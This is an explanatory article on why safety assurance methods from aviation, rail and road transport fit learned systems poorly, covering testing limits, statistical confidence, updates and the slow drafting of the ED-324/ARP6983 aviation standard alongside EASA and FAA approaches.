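# How unresolved assurance problems have slowed or redirected the adoption of AI

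## What is assurance, and why do learned systems strain it?

Safety assurance is the evidence and argument that justify confidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In aviation, rail, medicine and road transport, developers have to supply it before people rely on a machine that could kill them. Engineers developed the methods for physical equipment and later extended them to hand-written software. These methods fit machine learning badly because a learned system's behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules an engineer wrote. The poor fit has held back some uses of AI, narrowed others, and led some developers to change what they planned to build.

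Two small systems, each designed to stop a train before it hits someone, illustrate the problem. In the first, a sensor measures the distance to whatever is ahead, and a program applies the brakes when that distance falls below a limit. The second uses a neural network, a very large arithmetic formula that takes a camera image and outputs whether there is a person on the track. If it detects a person, the system applies the brakes. A training algorithm adjusts the numbers in the formula, called weights, until the output fits a collection of example pictures.

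### The chain for the braking program

Safety work starts with hazard analysis, in which engineers list the ways the system could hurt somebody, and how badly. A braking function has two obvious hazards, failing to brake and braking when nothing is there. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, built an emergency braking system for a simulated car. They rated a missed pedestrian as the more severe hazard, but the driver can still prevent that one by braking, whereas the driver can do nothing about sudden, needless braking. Railway signalling favours stopping more strongly. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) gives the example of a signal for which a wrong "stop" might be tolerable once in 10,000 hours, and a wrong "go" only once in 100 million hours.

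Nobody can run a test for 100 million hours, so engineers mostly control the rigour of the work that goes into software instead. They can estimate failure rates for parts that wear out, but software does not wear out. It fails because somebody made a mistake in specifying or building it, and the same inputs under the same conditions produce the same failure every time. Engineers therefore use integrity levels, which grade the rigour required by how much harm a failure could do. Aviation's levels run from A, for functions whose failure would be catastrophic, down to E, where failure has no effect on safety. Rail and general industry use safety integrity levels, or SILs, from SIL 4 (the strictest) to SIL 1. A SIL describes the engineering effort, and Abbott Risk Consulting's *Safety Integrity within Engineering Safety Management* (2022), a guide for the railway industry, warns against reading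 it as a measure of safety. A system built to SIL 2 may perform as well as expected of SIL 4, and the reverse can also happen.

The next step is to write requirements. One requirement for the braking program might be to apply full braking within a fifth of a second when the measured distance is below 200 metres. A programmer turns that into a few lines of code. Engineers then keep a record that links each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. The record must also link each piece of code back to a requirement. This two-way linking is called traceability.

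Tests written from the requirements show that the program does what it should. They do not show that it does nothing else. Suppose a programmer left in a branch that switches the brakes off during maintenance. No requirement mentions it, so no test runs it. Structural coverage, a measure of how much of the code the tests actually exercised, is there to expose such leftovers. As Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues (2001), in *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, explain, the demand in aviation rises with the level:

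- At level C, the tests must run every statement.
- At level B, they must also make every decision come out both true and false.
- At level A, they must also show that each condition inside a decision can change the outcome by itself.

If the program brakes when the distance is short *or* the driver presses a button, three tests meet the level A rule: short distance alone, button alone, and neither. For a decision with *n* inputs, the rule requires at least *n* + 1 tests, while testing every combination requires 2ⁿ. With 36 inputs, testing every combination at 100 tests a second would take almost 22 years.

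Finally, someone outside the development team reviews the result. Under EN 50126, a European rail standard, the independent safety assessor must give a professional view on whether the product is fit for its intended use (Risktec, *CSM-RA and EN 50126*).

The chain can fail even for ordinary software. When an Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy wind in 1993, its software delayed reverse thrust because the landing gear was not yet compressed on both sides. The aircraft skidded on the wet surface and overran the runway. The National Research Council points out that the software met its specification, but the specification was wrong. Still, the error was in one written condition, where a reviewer could have found it.

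### The same chain for the neural network

Hazard analysis stays largely the same when a system switches to a neural network, because failing to detect a person is the same hazard whatever the cause. The method for assigning an integrity level also stays largely the same. The assurance process first fails at the requirements stage.

Nobody has a full specification of "person". The image sequences in *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (Müller, 2025), taken from two railway datasets, include people lying on the tracks, under umbrellas, in odd postures or half hidden. Developers train a network on examples because they cannot write the rule down. They can still set a score for it to meet. Borg and colleagues required their network to identify pedestrians with 93% accuracy within 80 metres and to miss no more than 7% of them within 50 metres. They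 also required that in 99% of sequences of five images, no pedestrian should go undetected in more than one image. This last requirement is sensible because a lapse of a tenth of a second matters less than a long one.

The weakness of a score is that it averages over different situations. Suppose a test set contains 1,000 people, 50 of them lying down. A network that misses all 50 and nobody else has a miss rate of 5% and passes a 7% limit. *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems* (Hunter, McDermid and Burton, 2024) objects that purely statistical measures can hide rare kinds of situation in which the function does badly every time. Engineers can add a separate requirement for people lying down, but only if somebody has thought of that case.

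Traceability fails outright in a learned system. An engineer can point to the line of the braking program that implements the 200-metre rule, but no weight or group of weights in the network corresponds to "detect a person who is lying down" in a way that a reviewer could check. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) acknowledges in its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* that the links from higher to lower requirements "are broken" when the implementation is learned.

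Structural coverage also fails, because a neural network passes it too easily. The code that runs a network is a short routine of multiplications and additions, and every input goes through all of it. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) cites an experiment in which one randomly chosen input achieved 100% code coverage. The tester learns almost nothing from that result, because the network's behaviour is determined by its weights, not by branches in the code.

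Researchers have tried measuring coverage of the neurons, the small units that make up the network, instead of the code. *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems* (2018) reports that full classical coverage is then either trivial or intractable, depending on the type of neuron. More fundamentally, it objects that engineers cannot fix in advance what a single neuron stands for, so exercising all of them may be weak evidence of safety. A decision tree, however, is a learned series of yes-or-no questions with real branches, and *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) notes that the ordinary coverage measures apply to it directly.

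Another problem is how the network behaves outside its training data. The braking program's rule determines what happens at 137 metres even if nobody tested that distance, but nothing comparable determines what the network does with a kind of image missing from its training set. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for two helicopter makers and an avionics company, lists this among the main hurdles to approval. One partial remedy is a runtime monitor, which watches the network in use and intervenes when it passes set limits. Borg and colleagues added a check that rejects images unlike the training data. This helps, but someone then has to show that the check itself works.

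Learned systems also make the assessor's job harder, because an assessor with no written rule to check against has to judge which misses matter. Müller ran three experiments in which volunteers played the auditor of a simulated person detector. Although they were told plainly that the detector could not take account of danger and only had to find people, their ratings depended most on how close the people were to the tracks. The volunteers were not professional assessors, and the detector's mistakes were invented for the study, so the result is suggestive at most.

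How much this matters depends on the integrity level. Dmitriev and colleagues went through the aviation software standard, DO-178C, and found that a network can meet every objective at level D, where a failure would have only minor effects. This is because the objectives that a network cannot meet apply only at stricter levels.

### Updates, and systems that keep learning

If the railway wants to give the braking program a new limit of 250 metres after approval, it changes one number and uses the trace records to find which tests to repeat. Even for a change this small, the National Research Council holds that "a modified system is a new system", but it expects most of the old evidence to be reusable. Retraining a network on new pictures may change all of its weights at once, and there is no trace to show which of the old results still hold. This makes it harder to improve the network with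 new data, which is much of the attraction of using one. *Towards a safe MLOps Process for the Continuous Development and Safety Assurance* (2023), from a German project on driverless regional trains, contrasts the railway practice of validating software during design with the repeated development and reassessment that learned functions need.

A network that changes only through such deliberate updates is a frozen model. Its weights stay fixed in use, and each version can go through assurance before release. Medical regulators call such a model "locked", and the FAA calls it "learned AI", as opposed to "learning AI". A model that keeps learning in use has no fixed version to examine, so its developer would have to assure the learning process itself and show that it could never make the system worse in a way that matters. The FAA treats that as a research topic. Nearly all practical debate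 about approval therefore concerns frozen models, which still present the difficulties described above.

### What a certificate rests on

Assurance differs from certification, which is a formal decision by an authority or accredited body that a product meets the required standard. Rushby's *Sufficient Evidence?* describes certification as analysis of the developer's case for the system. That case, a structured argument backed by evidence, is usually called a safety case. A safety case can exist without a certificate. Borg and colleagues assembled a complete one, with 34 pieces of evidence, but warn that nobody should ever put their system in a real vehicle. A certificate can also be issued on weak assurance. The National Research Council complained in 2007 that the testing many certification schemes accepted could not generally support claims of high dependability.

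That complaint was partly about the kind of evidence. Process evidence concerns how people built the system, such as which standard they followed, who reviewed what, and how they ran the tests. Product evidence concerns the finished system, such as a measurement showing that the brakes come on. The council found that good process was too weakly linked to good software to stand in for proof, and *A Direct Path to Dependable Software* (2009) likewise argued that developers should produce direct evidence about the software.

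Learned systems sharpen this old dispute. Process evidence is still easy to collect, since a developer can document every picture and every training run. But the broken links took away much of the product evidence, and most of what remains is test scores. The FAA still wants product evidence. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the agency worries that aviation's draft standard for machine learning focuses too much on the development process and too little on the deployed model.

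### Delay, restriction and redirection

A system stays out of use if it fails a good safety test or if nobody has a good test for it, but only the second case is an assurance problem. If a railway rejects a person detector because it misses too many people, the safety process is working as it should.

An assurance problem delays a use of AI when the technology could plausibly do the job but there is no accepted way to show that it is safe enough. A late launch is weak evidence of such a delay, because launches also slip when sensors underperform or money runs out. Stronger evidence is a dated plan, a later date of entry into service, and a document from the time in which the developer or regulator gives the missing method as the reason. It also helps if the same function entered service sooner in a place that required less proof. The FAA says that uncertainty about acceptable methods is a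 barrier to adoption, but this is a general judgement and does not show that any particular product was delayed.

Restriction means approving a system for less than it was designed to do or could do. The authority may confine the system to a low integrity level, to a narrow operational design domain (the stated places, weather, speeds and traffic in which it may work), or to an advisory role in which a human makes the decision. This is the easiest outcome to document, because the limits appear in approvals and official guidance, often with the reason. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency, for example, has said that it will at first accept no learned components at levels A or B. Such documents do not show whether anyone was ready to build a system for the excluded use.

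Redirection is a change in what a developer builds, for whom, or under which legal category, made because the first plan could not be assured. If the developer gives up on trains and sells the person detector to warehouses, it has redirected the product, whereas a railway that keeps the detector but only lets it warn a driver has restricted its use. Evidence of redirection must include a record of the original plan, a record of what replaced it, and some sign that assurance drove the change, such as a regulator's refusal shortly before. Claims of redirection need the most care because companies seldom publish the plans they drop, and a developer may move to an easier market only because it is more profitable.

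## How much testing would show that a learned system is safe?

When nobody can trace a system's behaviour back to written requirements, the obvious alternative is to run the system for a long time and count its failures, without examining how it works. This works well for modest safety targets, but a short calculation shows that testing for the strictest ones would take far longer than any developer could wait.

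### The 3/r rule

Suppose a system fails with probability *r* on each trial, where a trial could be an hour of flight, a mile of driving or an encounter with an obstacle. If the trials are independent, the chance of completing *n* of them without a failure is (1 − *r*)ⁿ, which for small *r* is very close to e^(−*rn*). To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below *r*, testers need a test so long that a system failing at rate *r* would get through it cleanly at most 5% of the time:

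e^(−*rn*) ≤ 0.05, which gives *n* ≥ −ln(0.05)/*r* ≈ 3/*r*

The exact figures are close to the rule's. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, gives 29 failure-free trials for a limit of 0.1 and 2,995 for a limit of 0.001, where the rule gives 30 and 3,000. The "95%" means that a system with a failure rate at or above the limit would have had at most a 5% chance of completing the trials without a failure, though it is easy to misread as the probability that the system is safe.

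In civil aviation, the usual target for catastrophic failures is less than one per billion flight hours. The rule then gives 3 billion hours of testing, or about 340,000 years of nonstop flight by one aircraft. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even this target leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. An aircraft also has many systems that must each meet the target.

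Road deaths are more frequent, so less testing is needed. *Driving to Safety* (2016), a study by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, starts from the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show that they do no worse. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Waymo, the driverless taxi company, had driven more than 20 million miles by 2020 and has driven many times that since, but its software kept changing.

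Rail engineers have discussed a target under which a camera on a train would be allowed to miss 1% of obstacles. Showing that a camera meets this target takes only about 300 encounters without a miss, which a developer could stage in a few weeks. But a camera that misses 0.5% of obstacles, half the allowed rate, would still have a 78% chance of missing at least one in 300 and failing the test. If the testers allow one miss, they need about 470 encounters.

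### What the rule assumes

The trials must be independent. A camera that films one person for 30 seconds at ten images a second produces 300 images but only one encounter. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) count each decision of a car's safety monitor as one trial. They concede that independence is then "only approximate, at best", because one decision affects the next.

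The test conditions must also match the conditions of use, in kind and in frequency. If 15 of the 300 people in the rail test were lying down, a perfect score shows only that the detector misses fewer than about 18% of people in that position. To get the same level of assurance for people lying down as for people overall, a railway would need 300 encounters with people in that position, and another 300 for each other case it wants to assess separately.

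Finally, the system must not change during the test or afterwards. Developers of learned systems find this assumption the hardest to accept, because they want to keep retraining them.

### Why cleverer testing falls short

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, looked for ways to shorten reliability testing and found none that shortened it enough. For example, testers can run many copies of the software in parallel. But if the software just meets a requirement of a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight, 10,000 copies would run for 114 years on average before the first failure.

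Testers can also fix each bug as they find it, plot how the failure rate falls, and extend the line. This is called a reliability growth model. Butler and Finelli of NASA applied one to a program whose failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. On the fitted line, the program would meet the aviation requirement after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

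Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion by asking what an observer can reasonably believe about a program after watching it run. On their analysis, someone who starts with no opinion and sees 1,000 hours without failure should give the program even odds of running another 1,000 without failure. Even odds of a billion failure-free hours would require watching a billion hours without failure first. Debugging also brings diminishing returns, because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

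This means that nobody could know the software's reliability before years of use, not that the software is unreliable. The highest reliability that testing can demonstrate depends on the system and on how much testing its developer can do. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), looking back on the debate in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, complained that readers had credited them with fixed limits, such as one failure in 10,000 demands.

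### How ordinary software got past the limit

Aircraft can fly with critical software because regulators left software faults out of the billion-hour target. The avionics standard of the 1980s set no numerical requirement for software errors, on the grounds that no available method could estimate their probability with enough confidence, and gave guidance on good practice instead. Littlewood and Strigini described this as demanding a very low failure probability and then accepting "some other, insufficient method of certification". *Design for Validation* quotes Brian Perry, head of avionics at Britain's Civil Aviation Authority, as conceding that the authority could not fully verify the software of the Airbus A320, which it had certified.

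Evidence about the development process can justify more confidence in a system, but not a million times more. If a development method has met an ultra-high target in *n* projects out of *n*, and the assessor knows nothing else, Littlewood and Strigini estimate the probability that the next project will succeed as (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes out of ten, that is 11/12, so the next product still has about an 8% chance of missing the target. Evidence about the design helps more. Engineers can keep a program simple, change little from a trusted predecessor, and isolate the dangerous functions so that reviewers can check them thoroughly.

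According to *CUBICS* (2026), a method for estimating the performance of learned components, developers typically neither have nor need complete statistical evidence for a whole system. They combine figures for some components with qualitative argument about the rest. Most industries still work this way. Qualitative argument is weaker for a learned component because reviewers cannot read its design. The safety case therefore depends more on testing, which cannot provide enough evidence at the strictest safety levels.

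### Starting from prior evidence

An assessor who already had good reason to trust the system could accept a shorter test. Bayesian statistics can take such reasons into account by having the assessor assign a prior probability to each possible failure rate and update these probabilities with the test results. But a test without failures provides little information, so the answer depends heavily on details of the prior that nobody can justify.

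Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, address this with conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor only has to state a limited belief, such as 90% confidence that a driverless car is 100 times safer than human drivers. Many prior distributions fit that belief, and the method uses the one that gives the least favourable conclusion. In this example, the worst prior assigns a 90% probability to the car only just meeting the goal and 10% to its being slightly worse than human drivers.

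The odds that the car is too dangerous therefore start at 1 to 9, and reaching 95% confidence means reducing them to 1 to 19. Clean driving only has to roughly halve the odds, which takes 69 million miles instead of RAND's 275 million. An assessor with 10% confidence that the car meets the goal starts from odds of 9 to 1 and has to reduce them by a factor of 171, which takes 476 million miles.

The whole reduction in testing thus comes from the prior confidence, which has to be justified. Zhao and colleagues suggest backing up the learned driver with a simple safety subsystem that engineers can verify in the conventional way. This seems reasonable for a car that can pull over and stop, although 90% confidence in a hundredfold improvement is still a lot to expect from such a subsystem. At the reliability levels aviation requires, nearly all the confidence would have to come from the prior.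 In Littlewood and Strigini's example, an observer who wants a median time to failure of a million hours but will test for only a thousand essentially has to believe in the million hours before testing starts.

Another option is to accept modest confidence at first and limit the possible harm. Salako and Muhammad describe a proposal called confidence bootstrapping, in which a developer starts with a small deployment to keep the total risk low, then uses its safe operation to justify a larger one. Because the deployment serves as a test, the public bears some of the risk.

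### Simulation and proxy events

Testers can simulate billions of miles of driving and concentrate on dangerous situations. In a technique called importance sampling, they generate rare hazards far more often than they occur on the road, then scale the results down to match the hazards' true frequency. This can greatly reduce the testing needed if the simulator is accurate and the testers know the true frequencies.

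Littlewood and Strigini accept that cheap computing has made very long tests feasible, but confidence in the results then depends on the test equipment and on the "oracle", the program that decides whether each output was right. Testing a learned camera system in simulation raises a further doubt, because the system may respond differently to a simulated pedestrian than to a real one. Even ten billion simulated miles would not show whether it does, though a comparison with real images might.

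Frequent events offer a cheaper route than rare ones. Kalra and Paddock's figures for three kinds of event show how much cheaper:

| What the cars must show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than this, with no such event during the test | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles | 1.6 million miles |
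| A rate 20% lower, where the test has an 80% chance of detecting the difference | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles | 65 million miles |

A large fleet can drive enough miles to measure its injury and crash rates. Those rates are evidence about deaths only if the ratio of deaths to crashes is the same for driverless cars as for human drivers, which is doubtful. Drunkenness plays a part in 41% of fatal crashes in the US, according to Kalra and Paddock. Fatal crashes of driverless cars will have other causes, and could be rarer or more common relative to minor ones.

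Developers also record disengagements, the moments when a human safety driver takes over. These are even more frequent, but Zhao and colleagues argue that they are a poor measure of safety. A nervous driver takes over too often, and a driver who has come to trust the car may not take over in time. As the software improves, drivers may pay less attention, so the count can fall because they miss problems.

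### Two channels and coincident failures

Engineers routinely get high reliability from mediocre parts by duplicating them. Two detectors that each miss 1% of obstacles would both miss the same obstacle only once in 10,000 encounters if their misses were independent, but in practice they seldom are.

Littlewood and Strigini's explanation is that some inputs are difficult for both detectors. Suppose that 5% of encounters happen in fog, that each detector misses 20% of obstacles in fog, and that neither misses any in clear air. Each detector then has a miss rate of 1%, as before. Even if their misses in fog are independent, both detectors miss the same obstacle 4% of the time in fog, so the pair misses 0.2% of all obstacles. That is one-fifth of the miss rate of a single detector, but 20 times the rate calculated by assuming that the detectors fail independently across all encounters.

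The best-known test of independence used conventional software. Knight and Leveson compared 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, as Butler and Finelli recount. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and the experimenters rejected independence at the 99% confidence level. The explanation for these shared failures doesn't depend on people having written the code, so it should apply to learned detectors too. Two networks trained on the same pictures would share any gaps in those pictures. Using different sensors should help, since fog that blinds a camera may not blind a radar, but someone still has to measure how often both fail together.

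That measurement brings back the original problem. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in 10 million hours. Testers could run them for a century, probably see no joint failure, and wrongly conclude that the versions fail independently.

### Formal proof

A mathematical proof covers every input, so engineers don't have to wait for rare ones to occur. Researchers have proved properties of small networks for aircraft collision avoidance, where the inputs are a few numbers and engineers can specify the correct output. Nobody can write such a proof for a person detector, because there is no full specification of its correct output. A proof can show that small changes to a particular image will not change the network's answer, but it can't show that the answer was right.

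Littlewood and Strigini raised a version of this objection for ordinary software. A proof applies to a formal description of the product and its surroundings, and the description may be wrong. They expected better tools to reduce errors in the proofs, but saw no such remedy for a description that doesn't match the world.

### What an update does to the evidence

On a strict view, every update resets the count of test miles to zero. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) says that testing supports a reliability claim only for the version tested, and that each new version needs some road testing of its own. A developer who updates monthly and wants the full 275 million miles for each version would need about 15,000 cars driving day and night.

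When engineers change conventional code, they can keep some of the old test results, but *Regression Test Selection for Updated Capability Modules in Compositional ML Systems* (2026) notes that a change to learned weights allows no comparable guarantee. A developer can still argue that the new version is probably no worse, but the value of the old miles then depends sharply on how probable that is. Zhao and colleagues consider a car that has driven 69 million clean miles, enough to support the claim that it is as safe as a human driver. The table shows how many more miles the updated version needs to support the same claim.

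| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | About 19 million |
| 80% | About 170 million |

At 80%, the new version needs more miles than the old one did from scratch, because the old version had a strong prior argument of its own and the new one has only a doubtful comparison.

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) finds that assessors tend to reuse old evidence either completely or not at all, and calculates an amount in between. In its example, the car stays the same and the season changes from winter to summer. Given 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones. The paper leaves software changes for future work.

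Frequent updates also create more chances to accept a bad one. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026), on robots that keep improving themselves, adds up the risk of accepting a bad update in each round. If that risk is 1%, the chance of accepting at least one bad update could be as high as 10% after ten rounds. After a hundred rounds the upper bound is 100%, which provides no assurance. Even the 1% figure holds only if the developer uses fresh test data each time or corrects for reusing the old data, because a system adjusted to pass a test will tend to pass it again.

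## Why are neural networks kept out of critical aircraft functions?

Regulators in Europe and the United States currently confine neural networks to aircraft functions whose failure would do limited harm. They have not banned networks from more critical functions, but they have no agreed method for showing that a network is good enough to land an aircraft by itself. Aviation's targets are too strict for testing alone to show that a network meets them. A committee of companies, regulators and universities has been working on a method since 2019, but its first standard is still a draft and does not cover the critical functions.

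### How aviation software wins approval

Development starts with ARP4754, a standard for aircraft and their systems. Engineers list what the aircraft has to do and use hazard analysis to give each function an integrity level. They then divide each function among systems, and each system into pieces of software and hardware, each with its own level. The software then follows DO-178C, and the electronics follow a related standard, DO-254.

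The assurance level depends on how a system is used, whatever the technology. Take a camera system that finds the runway during landing. If it only displays an estimate that the pilot can check by looking out of the window, a wrong estimate might create extra work for the pilot, which would put the function at level C or D. If the same system steers the aircraft down through fog, an error could kill everyone on board, so the function is level A.

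Under DO-178C, engineers refine the requirements in steps until a programmer can write the code from them without further information, and reviewers compare each step with the one above it. The law requires a safe aircraft but does not require DO-178C, which is a "means of compliance", a method that regulators have agreed to accept. A manufacturer may propose another method, but must persuade the regulator that it is as good. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that the FAA and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) both recognise DO-178C, so a manufacturer can follow one standard for both markets. Machine learning does not yet have a method that both regulators accept.

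### A network that kept learning in flight

NASA ran into the problem in the 2000s, when its Intelligent Flight Control System project flew a modified F-15 fighter with neural networks in the control software. The networks were meant to help a pilot keep control of a damaged aircraft. Control software relies on a model of how the aircraft responds when a control surface moves, and that model is wrong once a surface jams or breaks. In the later version of NASA's system, a network compared the aircraft's actual response with the expected one and adjusted the commands during flight to reduce the difference. Test pilots tried it with simulated failures, such as a tail surface locked in position.

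NASA could accept a lot of uncertainty about the software in its research flights because it had test pilots, a restricted range of flight conditions and conventional control software to fall back on. An airline would need evidence that the adaptation helps after every plausible kind of damage and never disrupts control of an undamaged aircraft. There is no accepted way to provide that evidence for a model that keeps learning in use.

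The technique has not entered airline service. It is hard to say how much of this is due to assurance problems, because such damage is rare and an airline would gain little from paying for the system anyway. But there is still no way to get it approved, since the FAA, EASA and the draft standard all start with networks that do not change in use.

### What the committee found in 2021

EUROCAE, a European body that writes aviation standards, and its American counterpart SAE International set up a joint committee on AI in June 2019. Its first report was due within six months, according to EUROCAE's committee page, *WG-114*, but took almost two years. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), usually called the Statement of Concerns, examines in 61 pages whether the existing standards for software, hardware and systems are compatible with how developers build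 machine learning.

Existing aviation standards are not sufficient on their own for assuring neural networks. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides by SAE International and EUROCAE for a meeting with the FAA, attributes this to the standards' assumption that people will produce a design that other people can read and trace, which a training algorithm does not do.

Training data poses another problem besides broken traceability. It takes over much of the job of the written specification, so a gap in the data can cause unintended behaviour that ordinary checks are poor at finding. The committee also worried about how learned components would work with conventional ones. For example, the software that receives the runway camera's estimate may expect either a valid position or a fault signal, but a network with no fault can still give a wrong position. Bezzecchi and colleagues note that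 designers of the surrounding system have to allow for this uncertainty, including in the safety analysis and in what the aircraft monitors and records.

### What the draft standard contains

The committee's document is called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. It leaves the existing standards unchanged and adds a layer between the system level and the software level. In this layer, engineers assure each "machine learning constituent" as a single item. A constituent is one or more models together with the data processing they need to run.

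Engineers usually draw aircraft development as a V. The left arm runs down from the aircraft's requirements to the code, and the right arm runs back up through tests that each check the work against the requirement opposite. The draft standard joins two Vs into a W. The idea came from a 2020 project between EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss company developing camera-based aids for pilots.

For the runway camera, the first V would go roughly like this:

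1. Engineers write requirements for the learned part, such as how far its estimate may be from the true position, in what weather and at which kinds of runway.
2. They collect images, label them, check the labels, and split the images into sets for training, validation and testing. The test images have to stay out of training, because a network can score well on pictures it has effectively memorised.
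3. They build and train the model, adjusting the design as they go.
4. They verify the results. This covers the trained model and also the datasets and the descriptions of how the data were processed, since an error in any of them can end up in the model.

The second V turns the trained model into something that runs on an aircraft. Developers train the model on powerful computers, using tools unsuitable for aircraft, then convert it to run on much smaller hardware. The conversion can shift its outputs slightly. Inspecting the converted software alone would not reveal this, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues, so engineers have to compare the model's behaviour before and after conversion, once it is part of the wider system. After that, the usual software and hardware standards apply.

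### What it leaves out, and when it is due

The standard's first edition covers only supervised learning, in which developers train a network on examples with known answers, and only models that do not change in use. It excludes cybersecurity and human factors. It also goes no higher than level C, so developers cannot use it if the hazard analysis produces a B or an A. The committee, which includes regulators, works by consensus, and its members have not agreed on even initial guidance for those two levels. The slides present the limit as a guard against the uncertainties of a new technology.

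The immediate gain is therefore rather small. Dmitriev and colleagues had already found that a network could meet every DO-178C objective at level D, so the new standard mainly adds a route to level C, along with a common procedure for both levels.

Even that document has been slow to appear. At the end of 2023 the committee was on draft 5B, and SAE Update (2024) reported "excellent progress" in resolving conflicting views. A ballot that closed in April 2025 drew about 1,800 comments. In August 2025 the committee planned to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) moved the date to the third quarter of 2026, and the committee's page now gives 31 December 2026 and still lists the document as a draft. It seems not to have been published by early December. The committee has also moved its target for the companion report of worked examples from the second quarter of 2026 to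 June 2027.

Part of the delay reflects how long aviation standards usually take. The committee that revised the previous software standard into DO-178C worked from 2005 to 2011, and it did not have to address neural networks. Seven years for a new standard that covers them is not obviously slow by comparison, but developers of learned systems have spent those years without settled requirements to meet.

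### Two regulators, two orders of work

Both regulators accept the Statement of Concerns. They differ on what to do while the standard is unfinished.

| | EASA | FAA |
|---|---|---|
| Order of work | General guidance first, then approvals | Individual projects first, then general standards |
| Main documents | Roadmaps (2020, 2023), concept papers (2021, 2024, draft 2026), proposed rules (2025) | Roadmap (2024), issue papers on individual projects |
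| Route for an early applicant | Project-specific conditions based on the concept papers | An issue paper that settles the method for that project |
| Where learned functions start | Nothing at level A or B; supervised learning before use | Low-risk functions, such as advice at level D; frozen models |
| Favoured evidence | Control of data, training and deployment | Measured properties of the deployed model |

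EASA classifies applications by how much they leave to the human, on a scale separate from the integrity levels A to E. In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) describes four levels. A Level 0 system processes information with no link to a decision, a Level 1 system assists a person, a Level 2 system acts under a person's oversight, and a Level 3 system operates with little or no human involvement in real time. A developer has to place each product on both scales, because a Level 1 system can still have a demanding integrity level if pilots depend on its advice.

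The European guidance centres on learning assurance, in which developers show that they have found and corrected errors in the learning process, so that the network performs as required and copes with inputs it has not seen. EASA also wants explanations of the network's behaviour that are technical for engineers and auditors and usable for pilots and controllers. Where nobody can fully explain a model, EASA expects extra safety measures to compensate. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, is less accommodating. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes it as calling "black box" systems unsuitable when people cannot understand or track how the systems reach decisions.

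One of EASA's objectives calls for a quantified limit on how much worse a network might do on new inputs than on the data its developers used. Statistics offers such a limit for a held-out test set. If the network gets some share of *n* independent test images wrong, the probability that its true error rate is higher than that share by more than *ε* is at most

e^(−2*nε*²)

Hoeffding's inequality implies that developers need about 15,000 test images to be 95% confident that the true error rate is no more than one percentage point above the measured one, and about 1.5 million for a tenth of a percentage point. The 3/*r* rule gives smaller numbers because it applies only when the test produces no errors. Both assume that the test images are a fair sample of the images the camera will capture in service.

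EASA wrote this objective before anyone had settled how to meet it. EASA's *Artificial Intelligence*, a notice about the MLEAP research project, describes a search for concrete ways to demonstrate generalisation, robustness and the representativeness of data. EASA warned that the 2024 concept paper was not yet definitive guidance. Applicants could use it to see what the agency was likely to ask for, and EASA could apply it to a particular project, but it had no general legal force.

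Formal rules are now on the way, partly because the EU's AI Act requires them. On 10 November 2025 EASA published NPA 2025-07, which proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. The proposal covers Levels 1 and 2. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026 to adapt the general framework to each branch of aviation. Comments closed in March. In September, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the agency had not yet published its responses.

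The rules also depend on the unfinished standard. NPA 2025-07 refers to the draft of ED-324, and EASA has publicly expressed concern that the final version will come too late to support its rulemaking. The agency's guidance already goes well beyond the standard. Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, which EASA (2026) released on 3 June, covers Level 3 systems and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. The committee has left reinforcement learning for a second edition of the standard.

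The FAA started later, in about 2022, by holding a series of technical meetings with industry. Its 2024 roadmap sets out principles but leaves the detailed requirements to future work. One principle is to keep the existing approval process wherever it works and invent new methods only where it clearly does not. Another is to gain experience first where less is at stake, for example on experimental aircraft, drones and cargo flights. The roadmap also warns against treating AI as a person, because responsibility has to stay with the people who design the system.

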